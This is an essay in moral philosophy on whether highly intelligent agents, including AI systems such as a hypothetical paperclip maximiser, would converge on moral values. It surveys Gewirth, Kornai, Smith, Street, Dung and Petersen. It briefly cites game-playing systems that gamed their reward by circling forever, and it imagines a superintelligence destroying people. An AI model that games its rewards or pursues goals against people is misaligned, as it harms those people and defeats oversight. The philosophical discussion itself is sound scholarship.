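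Beyleveld replies that the right in step 5 isn't yet a moral one. According to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019), it matters to the argument that an "ought" can refer to other people without placing a moral obligation on anyone in particular. At this stage the agent demands non-interference only for the sake of its own purposes, and it doesn't have to suppose that others have any reason to comply.

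An agent could easily claim a right in this weak sense, but then step 6 shows only that every agent can make the same sort of demand for its own purposes. A paperclip maximiser can agree that, by a staple maximiser's standards, it ought to leave the staple factory alone, and still demolish it. If the right in step 5 were strong enough to bind others, generalising it would lead to morality, but the agent would have no need to claim a right that strong.

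Beyleveld and Gewirth defend step 6 by arguing that agency is a sufficient ground for the claim. If I say that I have the right because I am clever, I must accept that I would lack it if I were less clever. But I would need freedom just as much then, so I would still have to claim the right. My ground must therefore be that I am an agent, and every other agent has the same ground. This is a good argument against someone who claims a moral right for himself and invents a reason to deny it to others, but it doesn't work against an agent that never claimed a moral right.

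### Binding machines with a proof

Kornai proposed using Gewirth's argument to limit the harm that artificial agents could do. He draws an analogy with mathematics, where we know that no future machine could square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its goals or code. He thinks a formal proof of Gewirth's argument would bind any machine that acts for purposes and can follow the proof. For such machines, it would "trump the Orthogonality Thesis".

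One critic complained that Gewirth turns wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai welcomes this, because more competent machines would then behave better and restrain the less competent ones. He wants a formal proof because he thinks safe machines can make at most one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, whereas he estimates that at least one in a million papers in mathematics and physics contains faulty reasoning.

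But proving that an act is wrong doesn't prove that it is impossible. An agent can't square the circle, but it may well succeed if it tries to kill someone. At most, the proof would show that it can't do so without contradicting itself. Kornai recognises this and describes three difficulties that would remain even if the proof were flawless.

A machine might not recognise people as agents. Most of us don't worry much about the freedom of goldfish, and a machine could regard us the same way. Kornai suggests that it might treat anything that looks and acts like an agent as one, as a precaution, but he can't show that it would have to.

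Even a machine that recognised us as agents might not mind contradicting itself. Kornai quotes Robert Nozick's remark that someone willing to be called irrational "can skip away happily maintaining his previous belief". Kornai is especially worried about self-deception, which he compares to eating cheesecake while knowing one shouldn't.

The third difficulty is that a proof is only as reliable as its logic, and a machine might use a different one. Kornai would like a further theorem showing that any logical system that can prove more than the one used for Gewirth's argument also proves Gewirth's principle. Agents that respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage. He admits that this is speculative.

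### The computer-checked version

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller turned Gewirth's argument into a formal proof using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every inference. Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic, which can generalise about properties and purposes as well as individuals. In higher-order logic, they represented José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic of conditional obligation, which can handle duties that arise only when someone has broken another duty, such as a duty to apologise.

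Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also needed a logic for the word "I", because Gewirth argues from the agent's own point of view. They took it from David Kaplan, who counts a sentence as valid if it is true whoever says it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. Gewirth claimed that his conclusion holds necessarily, but they confirmed only that it is valid in Kaplan's weaker sense.

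In their version, an agent has a right to something if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with the agent's having it. To make the argument valid, they had to supply or repair three premises:

- **Goodness:** if something is possible and, from an agent's perspective, necessarily good for that agent, then it ought to be the case.
- **Interference:** someone is interfering with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not actually possible.
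- **Ought implies ought to can:** if something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. This replaces Kant's principle that whatever ought to be the case is possible.

The proof is then short. An agent's freedom and well-being are necessarily good for it, so it ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for the agent to have them, so nobody ought to interfere, which means the agent has a right to them. Since the proof doesn't depend on who the agent is, every agent has this right. An ordinary laptop can check the proof in under a second. Another program found a model, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which all the premises are true, so they don't contradict one another.

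A valid proof shows that the conclusion is true if the premises are. The same program would also certify a valid argument with false premises. Someone who doesn't like the conclusion can reject a premise without contradiction, unless that premise is a logical truth. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they aren't trying to defend Gewirth against rival theories.

The premise about goodness is the one to question. With a for the agent and φ for what is good for it, it reads roughly:

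◇φ → O(φ | □Good(a, φ)).

Here ◇φ means that φ is possible, and the rest means that φ ought to be the case given that it is necessarily good for a. "Good" is relative to an agent but "ought", written O, is not, so the premise moves from what is good for one agent to what simply ought to be the case. Critics of Gewirth dispute this step. If we read O as "ought, by the standard of a's purposes", the same reasoning would show only that each agent's purposes require others to leave that agent alone, which a paperclip maximiser could accept without changing its behaviour.

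The premise about interference is odd too, since it implies that if a drought makes a farmer's well-being impossible, someone must be interfering with him. The proof also assumes that every agent is essentially an agent. It follows that anyone who is an agent from their own perspective is also an agent from everyone else's. This is harmless inside the proof, but it assumes away Kornai's problem about recognition. A real machine would still have to work out which things around it were agents.

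### Why be an agent?

David Enoch objected in 2006 that even if one of these arguments showed that nothing counts as an agent unless it respects others, someone could still ask why they should be an agent. They might be happy to be a "shmagent", his word for something very like an agent but without the aim or norm that makes it one. Similarly, under the rules of chess a player should try for checkmate, but that gives her a reason to try only if she has a reason to play chess.

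Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that agency is unlike chess because nobody can step outside it to decide whether to take part. Someone who wonders whether to be an agent is already deliberating, and deliberating is part of agency. In *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, Samuel (2022) summarises the idea as a domain "closed under its own characteristic activity". J. David Velleman similarly holds that someone who asks for a reason already has the aim that defines practical reasoning.

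Matthew Silverstein distinguishes two readings of Enoch's question. If an agent asks it, the norms of agency supply the answer. If we try to ask it from outside agency, nothing could count as a reason for or against any answer, so constitutivists have left no question unanswered.

Enoch replied in 2011 that being unable to leave an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to care about its standards. Someone forced by a kidnapper to play chess is still playing chess, but may have no reason to win. He added that the objection doesn't depend on a shmagent raising it, because even if nobody could coherently ask the question, constitutivists would still have to explain why an inescapable aim has any authority.

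Enoch seems to be right about authority, for much the same reason that Stroud was right about truth. But the convergence thesis doesn't require authority. If all intelligent agents followed some moral norm because they had no alternative, they would converge on it even if it had no authority over them.

Machines, though, may well have an alternative. Armstrong's simple machine with an oracle could pursue paperclips without any aim of unifying or understanding itself. Constitutivists could refuse to call it an agent, but that would not change its behaviour. Walden similarly distinguishes animal agency, which is acting effectively on one's beliefs and desires, from reflective agency, which also requires asking whether they provide good reasons. He argues that only reflective agents ask what they ought to do, so he derives his norms from reflective agency. Those norms would not apply to a paperclip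 maximiser that never asks whether paperclips are worth making.

### Do agents need one another?

Korsgaard and Velleman begin with a single agent trying to unify or understand itself. Samuel worries that such theories can produce only duties to oneself that happen to concern other people. If I promise myself to smile at strangers and then walk past one with a scowl, I have broken a promise, but I haven't wronged the stranger by breaking it.

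Walden therefore starts from the claim that nobody can be an agent entirely alone. An agent must have attitudes about particular things, and he argues that it has them only if a well-informed observer could interpret it as having them. Suppose Nigel wants to blow up Windsor Castle, but his guidebook has mixed it up with Buckingham Palace and he has made all his plans for the palace. He hasn't managed to form an intention about the castle, whatever he may think. The argument continues:

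1. An agent must therefore be interpretable.
2. A reflective agent must be sensitive to whatever its actions depend on, including its being interpretable.
3. Interpretation is a shared practice in which other people have authority, much as an umpire does in baseball.
4. So a reflective agent must recognise other people's authority to interpret it.

This doesn't yet amount to morality, since a man who robs someone in a dark alley is easy to interpret. Walden replies that people use their whole power of reasoning to interpret one another, and that their judgements about what makes sense depend partly on their judgements about what is right. Walden infers that the robber can't respect his victim as an interpreter while ignoring the victim's objection to the robbery. But people often accept someone's authority on one subject only. A batter who accepts the umpire's call doesn't have to take the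 umpire's advice about marriage, even though the umpire uses the same mind for both. Walden also concedes that the robber's reasons for carrying on might outweigh the victim's objections.

A paperclip maximiser would be unusually easy to interpret, because one goal explains nearly everything it does. Walden accepts that being interpretable doesn't by itself require an agent to treat its interpreters in any particular way. The maximiser might pay close attention to how people understood it, because people who knew what it wanted would be more willing to sell it steel. But it would treat their judgements only as useful information, not as having authority over it.

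Samuel argues that an agent can exist only among other agents, through mutual recognition. People learn to question their own inclinations because others, whom they recognise as judges like themselves, challenge those inclinations. For example, if I think you are competent to judge what is holy and I see you treating an object as holy, I have to ask whether I overlooked something.

Even so, Samuel doesn't think a single moral code follows. Just as a capacity for language can develop into English or Mandarin, mutual recognition can develop into societies with different duties. He imagines an honour society in which a blow is an insult and not a violation of someone's right over their own body. He regards our idea of a person, as someone whose standing doesn't depend on their role, as the result of a particular history. Velleman had made the more modest claim that the aim of self-understanding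 pushes people towards something like our moral way of life. According to Walden, Velleman has since retreated even from that, because agency varies too much between societies.

If Samuel is right, agents must share some social life, but they may still disagree about what they owe one another. His account is mainly about how creatures like us come to reflect, and developers might be able to build a machine that reflects even though no one has ever recognised it as an agent. Even a machine that learned to reflect among people might not go on needing them. Samuel says that an agent doesn't need to be in relationships with others at every moment to step back from its inclinations, though he notes that prolonged isolation can damage this ability in human beings. A paperclip maximiser might be less fragile, and could go on reflecting after destroying everyone who could recognise it as an agent.

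## Would fully informed and coherent agents want the same things?

A machine that reflects on its own could still have mistaken beliefs about the world and conflicting desires. If all agents corrected such faults, they might end up wanting the same things. Michael Smith argued for this in *The Moral Problem* (1994). *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes Smith as trying to explain how moral claims can be objective and also move people to act, given that motivation comes from desires. His answer was that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Moral reasons would then be the same for everyone, provided that all fully rational agents want the same things.

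### How far can deliberation take an agent?

Bernard Williams held that an agent's reasons depend on the motives it already has. On this view, a man who wants water has no reason to drink bleach, even if he thinks it is water, because he would stop wanting to drink it once he learned the truth. But if nothing he cares about could lead him, after careful thought, to help a stranger, he has no reason to help. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser has reason to buy steel but no reason to spare a forest, unless sparing it would lead to more paperclips.

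Smith accepted most of Williams's account of deliberation. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, lists the conditions in Williams's account: the agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes using its imagination. Smith added that the agent must not be depressed or apathetic, and must want its desires as a whole to be coherent and justified. He meant the demand for justification to lead from Williams's view to one on which everyone has the same reasons. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, argues that rational deliberation doesn't require the agent to want this justification.

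None of these conditions states what an agent must end up wanting. If one did, convergence would be true by definition.

"Wanting the same things" can mean two things. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the same outcome. If we each want the larger slice for ourselves, we want the same kind of thing, but we may still fight over the cake. Smith has this second kind of agreement in mind. The agreement also has to be fairly detailed. Perhaps all rational agents want to avoid mistakes, but that isn't enough, because a paperclip maximiser can want that too.

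### Tastes and ideals

No amount of information will make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, but Smith argues that people with different tastes could still agree about what to do in every set of circumstances, because a person's tastes are part of their circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he agrees that if he preferred wine, a bar with very good wine would give him a reason to go there.

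Sobel thinks this reply works for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He opposes cruelty unconditionally, and wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. Smith is right only if all fully rational agents agree about which preferences are mere tastes and also share every ideal. They would have to share even personal ideals that nobody regards as moral, such as wanting to dress fashionably even when one no longer cares about looking fashionable.

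A paperclip maximiser would think it should go on making paperclips even if someone rebuilt it to love staples, so it doesn't treat paperclips as a matter of taste. A staple maximiser would likewise think it should go on making staples even if someone rebuilt it to love paperclips. Each could know everything about the other without changing its mind, so Smith would have to say that their desires are incoherent or unjustified.

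### Would disagreement leave everyone without reasons?

Smith also claimed that nobody has any reasons unless fully rational agents converge. One of his arguments is that people who disagree about reasons must be talking about the same thing. If reasons varied with the speaker's desires, "there is a reason to do this" would mean something different for each speaker. Sobel answers that two people can still disagree about the reasons of a third. Whether Maria has a reason to move abroad depends on what she would want after proper deliberation, and her friends can be right or wrong about that, just as they can be about how red wine affects the body.

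Smith's other argument is that an agent's present desires are arbitrary, so if its rational desires depend on them, those are arbitrary too and can't give it reasons. This is very close to step 3 of the regress argument. Sobel replies that Smith's argument assumes what is in dispute. He says his preference for chocolate is arbitrary in the sense that he could be rational without it, but it still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. He also finds it hard to believe that he would have no reason to avoid pain if rational agents turned out to disagree.

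Smith was optimistic about convergence because moral argument tends to produce agreement. He thought the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths that are far from obvious. Sobel objects that many successful arguments contained errors of fact or logic, relied on religious authority, or were aimed at people in no position to object. Others persuaded people who already shared a moral education and vocabulary. Anyone who uses the word "cruel" in the ordinary way, for example, already agrees to condemn certain acts. A series of cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree would be better evidence, but only about human beings, and Smith needs agreement among all possible agents. If agreement among actual agents were enough, Sobel remarks, we could make ourselves right by killing everyone who disagreed.

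### Smith's second attempt

Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that his case for convergence failed. He illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both excel at philosophy. Each makes his own views as coherent as he can, examines the other's premises, and rejects them on grounds he finds satisfactory. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people can justify to one another.

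To defend convergence, Smith has to say that at least one of the agents who disagree started from bad premises. He can't identify the bad premises as those that lead away from the moral truth, because he was using convergence to show that there is a moral truth. In 1994 he blamed persistent disagreement on group-think and intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't say what these were without assuming the answer.

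Smith's new argument, like the one about rational capacities described earlier, starts from what an agent is. We can rank agents by how well they do what agents do, and the best would do what they have most reason to do, and would do so robustly rather than by luck. An agent that acts on its present desires may make itself less able to do what it will later have most reason to do, or other agents may get in its way. Smith thinks both dangers would shrink if all ideal agents had a strong desire that everyone be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and another not to interfere with anyone doing so. He prefers whichever theory of reasons makes ideal agents more robust, and concludes that an agent without these desires is open to criticism.

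This argument no longer relies on the claim that arbitrary desires can't provide reasons. But robustness is Smith's test for theories of reasons, and an agent may have a different test for itself. A paperclip maximiser wants paperclip production to be robust. It could protect production by overpowering its rivals, and a strong desire to help everyone would probably get in the way. Smith also makes things easier for his ideal agents by assuming that all the other agents in their world are ideal too.

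### Pain on a future Tuesday

Parfit's man who would choose agony on a future Tuesday has no false beliefs. He knows how much the agony will hurt, that he will be the one to feel it, and that the days of the week are a convention. Parfit concludes that a desire can be irrational even if it rests on no factual mistake. Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper on what she called ideally coherent eccentrics, where she distinguished two versions of him.

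In the first version, the agent, whom Street calls Hortense, is indifferent to Tuesday pain only until Tuesday arrives. Petersen (2016) retells her story in *Superintelligence as superethical*. Hortense books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her there. She is also easy to exploit. On Monday she would pay $10 to move a nearly painless operation from Wednesday to Tuesday and have it without anaesthetic, and on Tuesday morning she would pay another $10 to move it back. Street describes her as at war with herself, and Petersen calls her practical reasoning incoherent.

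Street's other agent, Indy, is at peace. A strange evolutionary history has made him detached from pain every seventh day, as a Buddhist monk might be. He feels the pain but it doesn't distress him, so he never regrets scheduling it for those days, and he seems perfectly sane.

Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, argues that Indy seems sane only because he isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out what day it was. What he cares about is distress, and he happens not to feel any on Tuesdays. For a proper test, Chappell imagines a man whose mind works the same way every day and who disregards certain pains simply because they fall on a Tuesday. He then offers a choice:

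1. intense suffering on Tuesday, which may include brainwashing him into thinking that it is Wednesday;
2. moderate suffering on Wednesday.

If Indy is truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, he picks the first option, and then he no longer seems sane. If he picks the second, he cares about that suffering after all.

Chappell is persuasive about which case we should discuss, and most people will share his view that the man is irrational. But Chappell bases that view on intuition and doesn't claim to have found a contradiction. If the man's preferences stay the same all week, he never undoes his own plans and nobody can charge him for changing his mind, so coherence doesn't count against him as it does against Hortense.

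### What must each side add to coherence?

Gibbard argued against Korsgaard with the example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise the suffering in the world. Caligula is harder to dismiss than the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays, because his goal contains no strange exception. A utilitarian wants the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering, and the reverse goal is just as simple and general. A rule against desires that draw arbitrary distinctions would therefore exclude the indifference to Tuesdays but not Caligula's desire.

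Street accepts that what an agent has reason to do depends on its "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points", as *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* (2025) quotes her. A coherent Caligula would then seem to have reason to torture people. Her answer to the regress of reasons is that someone who sets aside all their values and asks whether they have reason to value anything has given up the standards that could make sense of the question. On her view, an agent can question any of its values by appeal to the others, but it can't sensibly demand a reason for all of them at once.

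Street's conclusion that Caligula makes no mistake depends on both his coherence and the premise that no standard of reasons exists apart from an agent's own values. Parfit's side needs the opposite premise, that some things matter regardless of what anyone values, so suffering is bad no matter who feels it or on what day.

Even if Parfit's side is right, convergence doesn't follow. Some philosophers on that side distinguish procedural rationality (handling evidence well and avoiding incoherence) from substantive rationality (responding to the reasons there are). Caligula could have perfect procedural rationality, which is the kind that most resembles intelligence, and still be hopeless at responding to reasons. According to Petersen, Smith denied in 2009 that there is a clear line between the two kinds. But the lack of a clear line wouldn't show which substantive principle would stop Caligula,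 or why he would accept it.

If an informed, coherent and very intelligent Caligula is possible, the strongest form of the convergence thesis is false, even if he is wrong about what matters. An opponent of convergence therefore doesn't need to win the argument about reasons.

### From moral truth to moral action

Defenders of convergence can answer that such a Caligula is not possible, because nobody could know the moral truth and remain unmoved. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, takes up a version of this argument that Häggström set out in 2018:

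1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. Agents can know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

Philosophers take the premises seriously. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. For internalism the figure was 41.18%, and for its denial, externalism, 44.80%. But the argument works only if realism and internalism are both true, and Dung's figures don't show how many people hold both views. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap could be as low as 7% or as high as 41%. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the overlap smaller.

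"Internalism" also covers weaker views. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that something else can override this motivation. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and its concern for paperclips might outweigh its concern for morality. Dung also thinks the argument misunderstands what internalism means, so even unanimous support for internalism would not settle the matter.

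Dung grants the strongest version of internalism, on which moral judgement always motivates, and considers amoralists, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she recommends. Perhaps she means only that other people call it right. Internalism is a claim about when to call something a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict that people who learn enough ethics will start to care. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the strong internalist concludes that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting."

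A superintelligence without sincere moral judgements could still answer any question about ethics at least as well as we can. It would lack moral motivation, and Dung holds that this lack is independent of its intelligence. Someone could object that this motivation is a kind of understanding, so a machine without it lacks some knowledge that people have and isn't a superintelligence. But describing the motivation that way would not change what the machine can do.

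### Would general intelligence extend to morality?

Some defenders of the realist argument rely more on how general intelligence works than on what moral judgements mean. They argue that an agent capable of taking over the world would know calculus. It would also know that there can't be married bachelors, which it couldn't learn by observation alone. They ask why an agent that can reason its way to truths like these would miss moral ones. We can imagine a brilliant person who rejects evolution, they say, but we still expect a brilliant machine to accept it. They add that although evolution shaped us to reproduce, we came to see that it is irrational not to care what happens to us on future Tuesdays.

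The comparison with logic and mathematics is weakest on the point the argument most needs, which is that views like Caligula's contain a contradiction. Someone who believes in married bachelors contradicts himself, and thinking harder will expose the contradiction, but Caligula doesn't seem to contradict himself. If many moral outlooks are coherent, then reasoning that only removes conflicts will lead agents to different outlooks depending on where they start. Defenders of convergence reply that reasoning also sometimes lets us grasp something new. Even if this is true, they would still have to show that an agent that began with Caligula's values would grasp the same thing and care about it.

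The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning about morality and learning about the world depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a system that learned to respond well to evidence would normally also learn to respond to what matters ethically, and it would be hard to remove its ethical ability without damaging its ability to respond to evidence. He doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

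Dung answers that having an ability is different from wanting to use it. A paperclip maximiser may be better than anyone at moral reasoning, which would help it predict people. One objection is that people do revise their final goals when they think about morality. Dung suggests that a machine's final goals may be more like our most basic drives, such as wanting to breathe, which nobody reasons themselves out of. Or people may differ from machines in this respect.

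Dung thinks Railton's side would have to show that an agent can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain goals. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it a numerical reward, gives some evidence against this. Developers can train systems on very different rewards, and some game-playing systems learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. But Dung leaves open whether every reward could produce a system that can handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. If only some could, greater ability would indirectly limit a system's goals. That could support a version of convergence for most learning machines, though the limits might have nothing to do with morality.

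### Petersen's argument from coherence

Steve Petersen tries to argue from coherence to ethics without relying on moral truths. Like Totschnig, he starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what counts as a paperclip. Nobody could settle all such questions beforehand, so Petersen expects the machine to learn the details of its goal. But learning needs a standard of success, and any standard by which the machine judged its final goal would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen makes coherence the standard because it is definite enough to guide the machine but too formal to be a goal itself.

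The machine then has to make its goal coherent over time, and Hortense shows what happens to an agent that doesn't. Petersen continues:

1. The machine must cooperate with its future selves.
2. Software can copy, divide and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. What unites them is a shared goal.
3. The machine's makers passed their goal on to it, as it will to its descendants, so it belongs with them in the same way.
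4. The makers wanted useful paperclips, so it will too.
5. There is also no sharp line between the makers' goals and those of other people.
6. So the machine will look for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, which is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

A paperclip maximiser could reject the third step. It cares about its descendants because they will make paperclips. Its makers have already built it, so their wishes affect the number of future paperclips only if they can still help or interfere. Their intentions may be good evidence if the machine is unsure what its goal is, but only if it already takes its goal to be whatever they intended. Petersen's fifth step has the same weakness as Korsgaard's argument about interacting with oneself, because a vague boundary can still leave most people outside it.

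The last step would also need a way to combine goals that conflict. Suppose half of all people want to keep a forest and the other half want to cut it for timber. The machine could count the people on each side, weigh the strength of each person's wish, or give priority to those who live nearby. Each method could produce a coherent plan, so two machines trying to reconcile everyone's goals might still choose different plans.

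Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%, because his argument needs all its premises to be true. Six independent claims, each 82% likely, have about a 30% chance of all being true. He also admits that his argument doesn't cover a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify in advance, such as making clips of one exact alloy, shape and size.

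### The route that reflection takes

Singer and Scanlon disagree partly because they began with different convictions. But one person might also reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they thought about the same things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised this problem for theories that say people should value whatever an idealised version of them would value.

Suppose a woman is sure that she should ruin an expensive coat to save a drowning stranger, and also that she should save her own child before two strangers. If she thinks about the drowning stranger first, she may conclude that everyone's life counts equally, and later dismiss her feelings about her child as bias. If she thinks about her child first, she may conclude that we owe most to those close to us, and later treat the drowning stranger as a special case because he is right in front of her. She has considered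 both cases either way, so there seem to be two fully informed and coherent versions of her who want different things.

She could avoid this by choosing the best order in which to reflect, but she would need a standard for choosing it. If she uses her present values, the result depends on where she happens to start, and she can't use her idealised values without already knowing which version of herself to trust.

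The two routes might still lead to the same conclusion. A careful thinker would know that order can matter, go back over the cases, and perhaps find an argument that both versions accept. Nobody has shown that this must happen, even for one human being, and agents that start as far apart as a utilitarian and Caligula would have to change their views much more to agree.

People might also agree about values without being motivated to act on them. In 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered both whether people would converge on the same moral views and whether those views would motivate them to act. For example, everyone in a society could agree that they ought to give away most of what they own, and most of them might still keep it.
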